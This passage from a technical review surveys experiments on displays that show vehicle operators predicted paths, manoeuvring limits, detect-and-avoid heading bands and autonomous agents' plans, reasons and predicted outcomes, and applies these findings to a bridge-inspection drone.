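In questionnaires, the crews rated the airspeed limits most useful, followed by the bank-angle limits and then the vertical-speed limits, which were the newest and smallest addition to the screen. Pilots also reported that the limits made them more aware of events and of the aircraft's energy.

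The new displays also showed a predicted path up to five minutes ahead and gave alerts when that path was about to cross a limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from displaying the limits. Lombaerts and colleagues call the study exploratory for this reason and because it had so few crews.

### Limits or advice in a helicopter

*Design and Evaluation of a Constraint-Based Head-Up Display for Helicopter Obstacle Avoidance* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between showing pilots their limits and advising them what to do. Twelve helicopter pilots flew along a pipeline in a simulator at 60 knots, 30 feet above the ground, and had to clear 80-foot tree lines by at least 10 feet. All the pilots had a head-up display that projected flight information over the view ahead and drew a red outline 10 feet outside each obstacle.

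In some runs, this was the only help the pilots had. In others, an arrow filled up as the helicopter neared the trees and showed the pilot when to climb. If it was too late to climb over them at the current speed, the arrow turned into a cross. A third version, based on ecological interface design, drew a line at the steepest angle at which the helicopter could climb. If the line was above the red outline, the helicopter could clear the trees, and the pilot decided when to start climbing.

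At 60 knots, or 31 metres per second, the helicopter has enough spare power to climb at 19.5 degrees. But the designers allowed 0.8 seconds for the pilot to react, during which the helicopter travels 25 metres, and it travels another 61 metres while changing to the steeper path. Over a distance of 120 metres, that leaves only 34 metres at the full climb angle. The helicopter gains about 12 metres of height, so the display draws the limit line at 5.8 degrees.

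The line is exact only for an obstacle 120 metres away. When the helicopter is at 30 feet, the top of the red outline reaches the line at about 180 metres, but by the designers' own assumptions the helicopter could still clear the trees if the pilot began to react at about 137 metres. The line therefore marks the limit 1.4 seconds early. For an obstacle 100 metres away, the line instead shows about twice the height the helicopter can gain. A designer who reduces a capability prediction to one line has to check at which distances the line overstates that capability.

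Each pilot flew with all three displays, at both 300 and 200 metres of visibility. Occasionally the red outline appeared only 50 metres before the trees instead of 300. In the lower visibility, this left pilots about 0.7 seconds between seeing the trees and reaching the line's limit.

The displays did not significantly affect how accurately pilots held their speed, altitude or position over the pipeline. They did not significantly affect ratings of workload or situation awareness either, although the average ratings were somewhat better with the limit line. Poor visibility significantly worsened both ratings, so the questionnaires were sensitive enough to detect a large effect, but with 12 pilots the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

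The pilots may also have steered well enough without the displays to leave little room for improvement. The red outline already showed them what they had to clear, and each pilot repeated the same manoeuvre at about 180 tree lines (six obstacles per run, five runs per condition and six conditions). After that much practice, most could probably judge the climb by eye.

Showing the limits may have helped more when the outline appeared late. In those climbs, pilots using the basic display hit the trees or cleared them by less than 10 feet 17 per cent of the time in good visibility and 19 per cent in poor visibility. The lowest rates were 8 per cent with the limit line in good visibility and 10 per cent with the arrow in poor visibility. Each percentage comes from only 48 climbs, so 17 per cent is eight climbs and 8 per cent is four. Friesen and colleagues conclude that the limit line made pilots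 more resilient to surprises, but these numbers are too small to establish that.

On a scale of one to seven, pilots rated their confidence in the arrow at 6.2 in normal conditions but 4.4 when the outline appeared late. Their confidence in the limit line stayed almost constant, at 5.0 and 4.9. This pattern is plausible because the arrow depends on data about the obstacle, whereas the line depends only on what the helicopter can do. The pilots with under 1,000 hours' experience accounted for the limit line's lower rating in normal conditions. The four pilots with more than 3,000 hours were more comfortable with it, but they are too few to show that experience was the reason.

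### Predicting where the vehicle is now

Remote operators steer using delayed video, a problem that ship and aircraft crews don't have. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022), a study of remote driving over a 4G mobile network, attributes the delay to the camera, image processing, data transmission, the driver's reaction and the vehicle's response, and identifies data transmission as the bottleneck.

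Suppose the video from a drone arrives 0.3 seconds late and commands take 0.2 seconds to reach it. The drone is moving sideways at 2 metres per second, and the operator wants to stop it beside a crack in the concrete. When the crack appears in the middle of the picture, the drone is already 0.6 metres past it, and it will travel another 0.4 metres before the stop command arrives. If the operator then steers back and overshoots again, the drone will swing from side to side.

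*Augmented Reality Predictive Displays to Help Mitigate the Effects of Delayed Telesurgery* (2018) cites evidence of measurable overshoot and oscillation at a round-trip delay of only 50 milliseconds. Its remedy for remote surgery is to draw the predicted position of the surgical tools over the delayed camera image, so that the surgeon sees at once where the tools should be.

The calculation for a drone starts from the last state received and applies the commands that the operator has already sent. If the video takes d seconds to arrive and a command takes c, the display has to predict d + c seconds ahead of the picture. It can do this with the commands from the last d + c seconds, so it doesn't have to guess what the operator will do. The remaining errors come mainly from the wind and from inaccuracies in the model of the drone. An unexpected acceleration of 1 m/s² would cause an error of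 about 12 centimetres after half a second and 2 metres after two seconds.

Where the vehicle could go is one of the easier things to predict correctly, and experiments suggest that showing it to operators helps. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a study by Dybvik in which 57 people performed 20 per cent better with a simple predictive display. It also describes experiments by Zheng in which a delay between steering and seeing the vehicle's heading change affected people more than a delay in controlling its speed. This fits van Breda and Passenier's finding that people need the most help with anticipating turns.

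Other systems also predict the operator's intentions. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) used drivers' eye movements to help predict their intended path. In a simulator with human drivers, this improved control and reduced mental effort when the delay was longer than 200 milliseconds. It also worked better than a version without eye tracking at almost every delay tested. At delays shorter than 200 milliseconds, the eye tracker may not be worth adding.

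A predictive display can restore accurate steering even when a separate system prevents crashes. In a simulation with a round-trip delay of 500 milliseconds, *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) found that a vehicle with a predictive display followed the same path as one with no delay. The preset path deliberately led into obstacles, but the vehicle's own controller avoided them, even without the display. A drone with a fast onboard system for avoiding columns would likewise depend less on the operator's view. Because the path was preset, the test shows that the calculation can cancel the delay but gives little evidence of how people would drive.

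Recent work tries to generate the whole current camera view from delayed video. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) benchmarks off-the-shelf video models on this task without training them specially for it. According to the paper, vehicle displays have usually added symbols to the delayed video instead, and work on generated pictures has not tested how accurate they stay over time when the video is delayed and the surroundings change. Symbols let the operator of a drone near a bridge tell which part of the display is a prediction. A generated picture could look like ordinary video even where the model invented a column that the camera had not yet seen.

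Robots that act on their own are harder to predict because the operator can't tell their next actions from the commands already sent. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), people guided a swarm of robots to find targets, with and without a predictive display. Delay affected their control, and the display helped remove that effect. This suggests that prediction can help even when the operator isn't steering each robot.

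The experiment also identified *neglect benevolence*, in which the operator may do better to wait before sending another command because the robots need time to settle into a stable pattern. With delayed video, the swarm can look unsettled when it has already recovered, so the operator may interrupt it needlessly. A predictive display can show the recovery only if it includes the robots' own rules of movement, as Warner's supervisory prediction does.

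### Which results apply to drones?

The ship results should apply best to fixed-wing drones, which can't stop in the air. Suppose one is flying at 20 metres per second in a 30-degree bank. A straight line predicting its position in five seconds would end 100 metres ahead, but the drone would actually be about 70 metres ahead and 60 metres to the side. A curved line would correct most of this error, as it did for the ships, though the ships' predictions covered minutes rather than seconds.

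A multicopter can usually stop and hover while its operator thinks, so path prediction is probably less valuable for it than for a ship, at least when the link is fast and there is plenty of space. When the drone is moving quickly, the display should account for acceleration, which plays much the same role as a ship's rate of turn. In the earlier example of hard braking from 15 metres per second, a line predicting two seconds ahead from speed alone would be 10 metres too long.

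Delay makes prediction more useful to the drone operator but harder to provide, because any boundary of possible movements has to start from where the drone will be when the next command arrives. Remote operators also lack the physical sensations that warn an onboard crew of trouble. The NASA crews sat in a moving simulator, whereas Friesen and colleagues switched the motion off, so the helicopter test is more like remote flying in this respect.

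Training could matter even more. Channel pilots and airline crews are experts who already know how their vehicles respond, yet some of the NASA pilots still mistook a correct limit for a fault. A drone operator with a few weeks' training might make this mistake more often. But less experienced operators also have more to gain, because they are worse at predicting the vehicle's movement in their heads. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

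The autopilot does most of the steering on an autonomous drone, so a display that halves a human pilot's steering error may help little. The decision at the bridge is more like the airliner icing scenario, where ice had reduced what the aircraft could do, the standard limits did not reflect this, and crews who saw the new limits acted earlier. The rising headwind similarly shortens the drone's range, and a range boundary that shrinks with it could prompt the operator to call the drone back sooner.

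## Do displays that mark unsafe manoeuvres help remote pilots avoid other aircraft?

US aviation rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft and to stay "well clear" of them. A remote pilot has no cockpit window, so a large drone that shares airspace with crewed aircraft needs a *detect-and-avoid system*. Its sensors track nearby aircraft, its software predicts which ones will come too close, and a traffic display in the ground station warns the pilot.

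Many of these displays also mark *bands*, the ranges of heading and altitude that would lead to a conflict. Bands are a capability prediction, like the manoeuvring margins that van Breda showed to ship navigators, but drone researchers have tested them without also showing a recommended course.

### What "well clear" means in numbers

A pilot on board judges by eye how close is too close, but software needs a definition. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, give the one that US standards developers agreed on. A drone loses well clear when three conditions hold at the same time:

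0 ≤ τ ≤ 35 seconds, HMD ≤ 4,000 feet, |h| ≤ 450 feet

Here h is the present vertical distance between the two aircraft. HMD is the horizontal miss distance, the closest they will come horizontally if neither changes course. The third quantity, τ, estimates the time left before that closest point:

τ = (r² − D²) / (r c)

where r is the present horizontal distance, c is the speed at which it is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. Subtracting D² makes τ reach zero when the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart, so a slow approach at close range counts as a loss even if a collision is minutes away.

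### How a heading gets its colour

The software runs the same test on every heading that the display covers:

1. It simulates the drone turning to that heading and then flying straight.
2. It moves the other aircraft forward on its present course.
3. It checks whether the two lose well clear before the prediction horizon.
4. It colours the heading red if the loss would come within about 25 seconds and yellow if it would come later. If there would be no loss, the heading stays blank or turns green.

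It then tests altitudes in the same way. In the NASA simulator that Monk and Roberts describe in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, the test covered 270 degrees of heading and altitudes up to 2,000 feet above and below the drone.

Suppose two drones are flying at 120 knots at the same altitude, one east and the other north, and will collide in 95 seconds. They are 27,200 feet apart and closing at 286 feet per second, with a miss distance of zero. When they are 11,400 feet apart, 40 seconds before the collision, τ will fall to 35 seconds. The pilot of the eastbound drone therefore has 55 seconds before the drone loses well clear.

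Because the drones fly at the same speed, a turn of δ degrees to either side gives a miss distance of

R sin(δ/2)

where R is the present distance between them, if the turn takes no time. A 15-degree turn gives 3,550 feet, which is too close, and a 20-degree turn gives about 4,700 feet. The limit is 17 degrees. With a horizon of 85 seconds, the display draws a yellow band covering 17 degrees on each side of the present heading.

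If the pilot does nothing for 30 seconds, the band widens to 25 degrees on each side. The present heading turns red because the loss is now 25 seconds away. Turning 15 degrees right would bring the loss forward to 20 seconds, so that heading is also red. Turning 15 degrees left would delay it to 36 seconds, so that heading stays yellow.

Climbing also becomes less useful as time runs out. At 1,000 feet per minute, the drone takes 27 seconds to gain 450 feet, so it has ample time with 55 seconds left but slightly too little with 25.

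The simulated turn in step 1 matters more as the other aircraft gets closer. With 25 seconds left, a 26-degree turn to the right would give a miss distance of 4,190 feet if the drone could turn instantly, but 3,740 feet at a realistic two degrees per second. A display that left out the time taken to turn would mark this heading as safe, the same mistake the Delft designers made in their first version. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the whole manoeuvre.

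### Information, suggestions and instructions

NASA (2016) sorts detect-and-avoid displays by how much help they give. An *informative* display shows where other aircraft are and which are a threat, and the pilot works out what to do. A *suggestive* display shows a range of manoeuvres that would or would not work. A *directive* display recommends one manoeuvre.

In *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories*, Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues compare bands with older cockpit instruments. A flight director shows the pilot which way to steer to cancel an error, but not how large the error is. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, marks a green range of vertical speeds that the pilot has to fly. Bands show the pilot only what to avoid, so the pilot has to choose the manoeuvre.

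Suggestive guidance is used in DO-365, the US standard for large drones, which the standards organisation RTCA first published in May 2017. The standard requires displays to show the headings and altitudes predicted to lead to a loss of well clear. According to Monk and Roberts, the first edition required yellow and red bands to look different but left green bands for safe headings optional. A yellow alert normally gives the pilot time to ask air traffic control for permission to turn, while a red alert means the pilot should turn first and explain to controllers afterwards.

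Standards catalogues list DO-365C, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), as the current edition. RTCA has since amended it with Change 1, which *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards* (Unmanned Airspace) describes as improving the rules for controlled and extended airspace. The rules for approving equipment are still developing. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, April 2026) reported that test flights with remote pilots supplied data to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as it finalised its certification standards.

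### Does one recommended manoeuvre save time?

NASA ran a series of simulator experiments to help RTCA decide what the display must contain. An early experiment found that pilots responded faster with a display that combined several tools, but it could not show which tool was responsible. Rorie and Fern (2015) separated the effects of these tools in *The Impact of Integrated Maneuver Guidance Information on UAS Pilots*.

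Nine drone pilots flew a simulated MQ-9 Reaper along a 40-minute route with each of four displays. Each flight included eight encounters that would have ended in a loss of well clear if the pilot had done nothing. The basic display gave information only. The second added a "vector planner", which let the pilot test one heading or altitude at a time. The third added a single recommended manoeuvre instead of the planner, and the fourth had both tools.

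Rorie and Fern timed each step from the alert, through the call to air traffic control, to the final command. Pilots took 12 to 15 seconds on average to make the call, and the displays made no significant difference to this time. The recommendation cut the time pilots spent entering a manoeuvre by 46 to 70 per cent. The total response was about a third shorter, but with only nine pilots this difference was not statistically significant.

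Some of the time saved came from faster entry rather than faster decisions. The software had already typed the recommended manoeuvre into the controls, so a pilot who agreed with it only had to send it. Pilots accepted the recommendation 70 per cent of the time. With the vector planner, pilots took longer to enter a manoeuvre than they did with no guidance, probably because they spent time trying out headings.

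Rorie and Fern warn that a quick response can still be bad. They cite a separate analysis in which the display with both tools had the fewest and least severe losses of well clear, while the information-only and vector-planner displays had the most. This result is reasonable evidence that a recommendation helps more than information alone, but the experiment did not include bands.

### Testing the bands

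Mueller and colleagues tested bands with 16 active-duty military drone pilots, who flew one mission with each of four displays. Two of these were again an information-only display and a vector planner. The two new displays drew bands throughout a conflict, so pilots did not have to test each heading. "Stratway+" coloured every unsafe heading yellow, while "Omni Bands" marked each level of threat differently and coloured safe headings green. Unlike in the 2015 experiment, pilots had to enter every manoeuvre themselves.

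Each mission had six encounters that would have led to a loss of well clear if the pilot had not acted. The researchers counted only the losses they judged to be the pilot's responsibility, leaving out cases such as another aircraft turning towards the drone at the last moment. They also measured severity with an integral that combines how close the aircraft came with how long the loss lasted.

In *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays*, Monk and Roberts report what the pilots thought of the same four displays. The last column of the table gives the pilots' average rating of each display compared with information only, from 1 (significantly worse at helping them stay well clear) to 5 (significantly better).

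| Display | Encounters that ended in a loss | Total severity of losses | Pilots' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Just under 20% | 34.4 | – |
| Vector planner | About 10% | 30.9 | 2.56 |
| Stratway+ bands | 6% | 18.8 | 3.81 |
| Omni Bands | 4% | 3.7 | 4.81 |

Pilots had significantly fewer losses with either band display than with the information-only display. The two band displays did not differ significantly, and the advantage of Omni Bands over the vector planner was only borderline significant. Each display had fewer than 100 encounters, so 4 per cent is about four losses. None of the losses counted as a near mid-air collision.

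With information only, some losses occurred because pilots chose a turn that was too small. Others occurred because pilots avoided the aircraft but turned back to their route too soon and caused a new conflict. A band across the route back shows that the way is not yet clear, whereas an earlier alert would not prevent this mistake. Two pilots still turned back too early with Stratway+, possibly because its software used slightly different flight dynamics from the simulator's. With Omni Bands, the only losses counted against pilots happened when the aircraft were already moving apart, in which case the software gave no alert.

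Pilots could also watch a red band grow towards their current heading and be ready to turn when the alert sounded. They responded about equally fast with the two band displays and more slowly with the others, although with the vector planner they were only three to five seconds slower on average.

Half of the pilots flew with perfect data about other aircraft, and half flew with data containing errors similar to those measured in flight tests. The errors did not significantly affect the number or severity of losses, though with eight pilots in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But they caused false alarms. Drones and small aircraft often pass 500 feet apart vertically, only 50 feet more than the limit, so a small altitude error could make an alert flicker on and off. Pilots sometimes manoeuvred to avoid aircraft that were already far enough away.

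The pilots' opinions only partly matched their performance. Fourteen of the 16 ranked Omni Bands first, and they had the fewest losses with it. But they rated the vector planner as worse than information only, even though they had about half as many losses with the planner. Their ratings of trust in the displays' accuracy did not differ significantly.

### Are green bands necessary?

Some pilots in that experiment felt the green bands cluttered the screen. In *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, Monk and Roberts tested this with ten pilots. Half saw safe headings marked with green bands, and the other half saw them unmarked.

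Each group had one loss of well clear in the ordinary encounters, less than 1 per cent of the total. Pilots without green bands took 5.0 seconds on average to start responding, and pilots with them took 6.0. A new yellow band on a blank ring may be easier to notice than a green one changing colour. Pilots with green bands then entered their manoeuvre slightly faster (3.9 seconds compared with 4.7, a borderline difference), perhaps because they could see at once where to go. The two effects almost cancelled out, so total response times did not differ significantly.

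The experiment also tested what to show when no safe heading or altitude remains. In some encounters, another aircraft suddenly turned into the drone's path, which made a loss unavoidable. All the bands then turned red, and the display recommended the best way out. One version marked a range of headings with a green wedge, or a range of altitudes with a similar symbol. The other used an arrow that gave only the direction, such as left or up.

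Pilots took about nine seconds to respond with either version. The average loss was less severe with the wedge (0.86 on the severity scale, compared with 1.34), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Monk and Roberts report that pilots followed the recommendation in 98 per cent of cases. When every band is red, pilots have little reason to look for an alternative.

### When the pilot is busy with something else

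Pilots in these experiments met another aircraft every few minutes and knew that more were coming. On a real flight, hours may pass without a conflict. Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, therefore gave pilots another task to concentrate on.

Thirty-two pilots of crewed aircraft flew a simulated firefighting mission lasting about 45 minutes, searching the camera picture for hot spots and photographing them. Five aircraft triggered alerts, but only two required the drone to turn, climb or descend. Half the pilots had an information-only display, while the other half also saw bands and a coloured area to avoid on the map. For one of the two serious encounters, Williams switched off the spoken alert without telling the pilot.

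Williams concluded that the distraction did not make the bands and coloured area less effective, and that the standard's alert times did not need to change. Williams also recommended placing the traffic display as close as possible to where the pilot normally looks, with a separate alert box directly in view. In a questionnaire, pilots easily confused the symbol for "keep watching this aircraft" with the one for "avoid this aircraft" because both were yellow.

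Williams's study is a useful check on the NASA results because it used different alerting software and pilots with no experience of flying large drones. But each pilot had to avoid only two aircraft, so there were 32 encounters per type of display. The pilots had also just been trained on the traffic display, so they had a good idea of what the experiment was about.

An earlier FAA experiment by Williams and others found clear support for bands and coloured areas, but none for a marker showing where the two aircraft would be closest. The marker shows only what will happen on the present course.

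### Remote pilots who preferred a route

*User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) found strong support for directive guidance when it compared a recommended route with the bands of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The ACAS Xu standard works alongside DO-365 but uses a different method to calculate guidance. Engineers work out in advance how good each action would be in a very large number of situations and store the results in tables. Each second, the software uses these tables to mark which of 13 segments, each covering 15 degrees of heading, the pilot should avoid.

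The alternative system uses the planned routes of both aircraft. It runs A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to search for a path around the conflict, then draws the recommended route on the map.

Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of both systems in two encounters. One encounter had the same right-angle crossing and speeds as the example above, and in the other the courses met at 45 degrees. In the ACAS Xu videos, a simulated pilot always turned to the nearest edge of the band, then turned back towards the original course as soon as the band allowed it, so the drone zigzagged. It eventually passed in front of the other aircraft in the right-angle crossing, but in the 45-degree crossing it never got past and ended up flying alongside. With the recommended route, the drone turned right early, passed behind the other aircraft and continued to its destination.

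The earlier example shows how bands can allow such a poor choice. A 30-degree turn to the left or right gives the same miss distance, about 7,000 feet. The drones reach their closest point 75 seconds after a right turn but 130 seconds after a left turn, because the left turn leaves them flying in more similar directions. The bands would show both headings as equally safe.

Participants rated the route system significantly higher for competence and trust, and saw less risk in it. Eight of the nine preferred it, and the ninth had no preference. The differences in trust and risk were less certain, because the study was too small to measure effects of that size reliably. When asked to pick out a picture of the tracks the aircraft had flown, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time with either system.

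These ratings cannot show which system would prevent more losses of well clear, because no losses occurred in the videos and the participants made no decisions that could have caused or prevented one. Their opinion of ACAS Xu also depended partly on the simulated pilot. Several said they would have turned right at the start, which the bands allowed. If they had been flying, they might have had a better result with the bands and rated them higher, or they might have hesitated and turned too late. Finding out would require a test in which pilots fly the drone.

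Unlike ACAS Xu, the route system also had both aircraft's planned paths. It began its turn at least 160 seconds before the predicted collision, compared with about 100 seconds for ACAS Xu. Bands calculated from the same planned paths might also have been steadier, so the study doesn't separate the effect of recommending one route from the effect of having the planned paths. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two encounters and that the lack of interaction may have put ACAS Xu at a disadvantage. Two of them work at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, which developed the software for the route system.

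### Seeing every option or getting one

A recommendation is quicker to use than bands and can account for things they leave out, such as how long a detour will take. However, pilots rejected the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases in Rorie and Fern's experiment. A pilot with only a recommendation would then have to work out a different manoeuvre from basic traffic information, which led to the most losses in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. With bands, the pilot can see at once whether the alternative is safe.

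Bands can also warn against a manoeuvre before there is a conflict. In 2015, an F-16 fighter and a small Cessna collided near Moncks Corner in South Carolina. Theunissen and colleagues reconstructed the flight paths and ran them through a detect-and-avoid system. The two aircraft were on course to pass more than a nautical mile apart until the F-16 turned left about 25 seconds before the closest point. An alert would have come less than 15 seconds before the collision, probably too late, but the display would have shown a band to the left of the F-16's course 83 seconds before the turn. A system that only recommends a way out of a conflict would have shown nothing then.

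Theunissen and colleagues think the band would probably have kept the pilot from turning left. The reconstruction can't confirm this, because the pilot would have had to notice the band and refuse the turn if a controller had asked for it. Bands would not have helped in every case. In a 2009 collision over the Hudson River, the system would have given neither aircraft an early band, and the alert would have come less than 30 seconds before impact.

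One of Stroeve and colleagues' participants suggested drawing the recommended route over the bands. The pilot could then follow the route in most cases and use the bands to check it. But pilots might not check it, since people often accept automated advice without looking further. With NASA's recovery guidance, the pilot instead chooses a manoeuvre while safe options remain and gets a recommendation when none are left. No experiment described here directly compared losses of well clear across displays with bands, a recommended manoeuvre, or both.

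The operator at the bridge could not use a display made for a Reaper without changes. The well-clear distance of 4,000 feet is greater than the width of the work site, where the van is 1,200 metres (3,940 feet) from the drone. At 12 metres per second, the drone needs over 100 seconds to move that far. If a helicopter approached at 50 metres per second, almost every heading would already be yellow at the first alert, and the operator would do better to descend or land. The display would also need separate warnings for the bridge. ASTM's *F3442/F3442M* (2023), another detect-and-avoid standard, covers only avoiding crewed aircraft and leaves other drones, terrain and obstacles for later work.

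## What should the display show when the drone chooses its own actions?

The pilots in the detect-and-avoid experiments chose each manoeuvre themselves, so a display that marked the unsafe headings gave them most of what they needed. When an autonomous drone chooses the manoeuvre, a capability prediction still shows what the drone could do, but the operator also needs to know what it will probably do, why, and what the result is likely to be.

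Suppose the drone at the bridge has finished one pier and has 50 per cent of its charge left, with a headwind of 10 metres per second on the way home. It moves off along the bridge, and it might be going to the next pier, to the level ground at the end of the bridge, or round a column before it turns for home. All three are within range, so a map of the reachable area looks the same in each case. The choice matters, however, because the drone will land with 10 per cent of its charge if it flies home now, and with none if it photographs another pier first.

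### Plan, reason and expected result

The best-known model of what such a display should show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to people working with an agent, meaning a robot or software that makes its own plans.

- Level 1 covers the agent's present state, its goal and the action it proposes.
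- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the results it predicts, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain the prediction is.

At the bridge, Level 1 might read "next pier, then home" and Level 3 "31 per cent left at landing". Level 2 would add that the software assumed a headwind of 3 metres per second. The software calculated the 31 per cent correctly, but it used a wind speed that was right this morning and is wrong now. An operator who saw only the plan and the prediction would probably let the drone carry on, but also seeing the assumed wind would give them a chance to catch the mistake.

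In Endsley's model, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues treat the levels in their model as separate kinds of information, and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the plan and its projected outcome. Relying on only these is reasonable when the agent has the right information, but the operator can't always tell whether it does.

The model is meant to help operators calibrate their reliance on the agent. Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise whenever a display shows more, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They also list a case in which the operator correctly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one, which a simple count of rejections would miss.

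### A robot that carries supplies

One of the first displays based on the model is for the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), the robot weighs competing aims such as saving time and saving resources. It picks an action, such as moving forward, going round an obstacle or taking cover, and predicts how that action will affect its resources. A small panel of icons in the corner of the display shows the plan, the aim that mattered most in choosing it, and the predicted result.

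In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) explains how the panel shows Level 3. Red blocks next to an icon show predicted resource use, with one block for low, two for moderate and three for severe. A half-transparent block shows possible resource use, so one solid block and one half-transparent block mean that resource use will be low but might be moderate. On the map, a faint area surrounds each hazard and grows when the robot is less certain where the hazard is.

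A soldier can read the blocks in a moment, but they show only how much of a resource the robot will use, not how much it has left. If the bridge drone needs 40 per cent of a full charge to fly home, the display might show three blocks whether the battery is at 50 per cent or only 30. An earlier version of the robot's display avoided this problem by using one set of coloured icons for the robot's present resources, such as battery and communications, and another for what would remain at the end of the route (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*).

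### When the agent's advice is sometimes wrong

Testing whether such displays improve decisions requires an agent that makes mistakes. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight missions with each display, the alternative was better because of information the software didn't have, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

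The basic display showed only the plans. The second added reasons, in text and in a chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also marked uncertainty by making a wedge or vehicle icon half-transparent and adding a sentence to explain it, for example that the effect of fog on speed was unclear.

Bhaskara reports that participants accepted 87 per cent of the correct recommendations when the display showed the reasons, 11 percentage points more than when it showed the plans alone. When the display also showed uncertainty, they accepted 89 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. Each participant received only five correct recommendations per display, so showing the reasons led to about one more correct acceptance for every two participants, and adding uncertainty led to about one more for every ten.

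Cha and colleagues report that adding reasons improved performance and that adding uncertainty had a minimal further effect. The abstract states only that performance increased with the level of transparency, which could suggest that every layer helped. Neither workload nor response time rose with the extra information.

The acceptance figures measure only how often participants accepted good recommendations, but calibrated reliance also requires them to reject bad ones. Showing the software's reasons could help them do this when the software lacked relevant information. If the listed reasons are speed, coverage and vehicle capability, a participant who has just read about a blocked road can see that the road isn't on the list. A predicted result helps less, because software that has no data on the blockage will predict an arrival time as if the road were open.

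Mercado and colleagues' top layer showed uncertainty about results, so their experiment gives little evidence about showing the predicted results themselves. Stowers and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up, where every display showed plans and reasons, some added predicted results, and the fullest also added uncertainty. The display compared both plans on four scales (time, fuel, sensor coverage and general capability), with the most important on the left. A filled circle marked how well each plan was expected to do, and a hollow one meant that the prediction was uncertain.

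Participants accepted good advice most often with the fullest display and least often with reasons alone, but Bhaskara notes that the researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. The researchers did find that adding uncertainty to the display lowered its usability ratings, so participants may have done better with a display they found less usable.

Showing uncertainty looked more useful in the second experiment than in the first, but the display had also improved. In the first version, participants had to compare the plans across separate charts, and they made little use of the map. The new version put both plans on the same scale and placed the reason for any uncertainty beside the hollow circle. Cha and colleagues take this as a sign that how a display presents information matters as well as what it contains.

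### Did the predictions help, or just the extra information?

Nearly all of these experiments add one layer at a time and keep the earlier layers on the display. If people do better at Level 3, the prediction may have helped them, or any extra information about the agent might have helped as much. If they do worse, the prediction may be misleading or the screen may be too crowded.

An experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues on the supply robot, described in the 2018 paper on the transparency model, comes closest to separating these effects. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while monitoring the robot, and each used four displays: state and plan, then reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty. From time to time, they answered factual questions about the robot.

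Participants predicted the robot's future state more accurately with the predictions than without, as expected, since the answers were now on the screen. They also understood the robot's reasoning better than with the display that gave reasons alone. Seeing that a detour would save resources but take longer may have made it clearer which aim the robot was pursuing. The effect was modest, with the display accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in comprehension scores. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit, and workload did not change.

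Boyce and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested the earlier display. They divided 45 students into three groups. The first saw only the robot's present state, the second also saw zones that would help or endanger the robot, and the third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. When asked why the robot had just lost resources, the first group scored 31 per cent, the second 86 and the third 79. The second and third groups did not differ significantly across the questions that the researchers compared.

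The eight questions explain much of this result, because they covered the robot's present resources, the hazards in view and what had already happened, but not what would happen next. The experiment could therefore show that predictions did not help people understand the past, but it could not detect whether they improved people's expectations of the future.

Two experiments by Wright and colleagues were less encouraging. In 2015, participants chose among three routes for a team of soldiers, aiming to use as few resources as possible. The display with the most information included a bar graph of how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission. The graph predicted the outcome that mattered, but Bhaskara lists the study among those in which additional information made performance worse.

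In the 2016 study, the agent recommended route changes for a convoy. One display gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and another also gave the age of the report, such as one hour. The age was not a prediction, and participants had to decide for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog was still worth acting on. They made correct decisions about as often whether or not they saw the age. But Bhaskara also counts this study among those in which extra information did harm, presumably on another measure.

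| Experiment | What the fuller displays added to the reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty about results | Correct acceptances 89% instead of 87%, not significant |
| Stowers and colleagues | Predictions, then uncertainty | Most correct acceptances with both, but lower usability ratings |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Predictions, then uncertainty | Better understanding with predictions, no further gain from uncertainty |
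| Boyce and colleagues | Predictions and uncertainty together | No gain, but no questions about the future |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | Effect of each route on total resource use | Worse performance with additional information |
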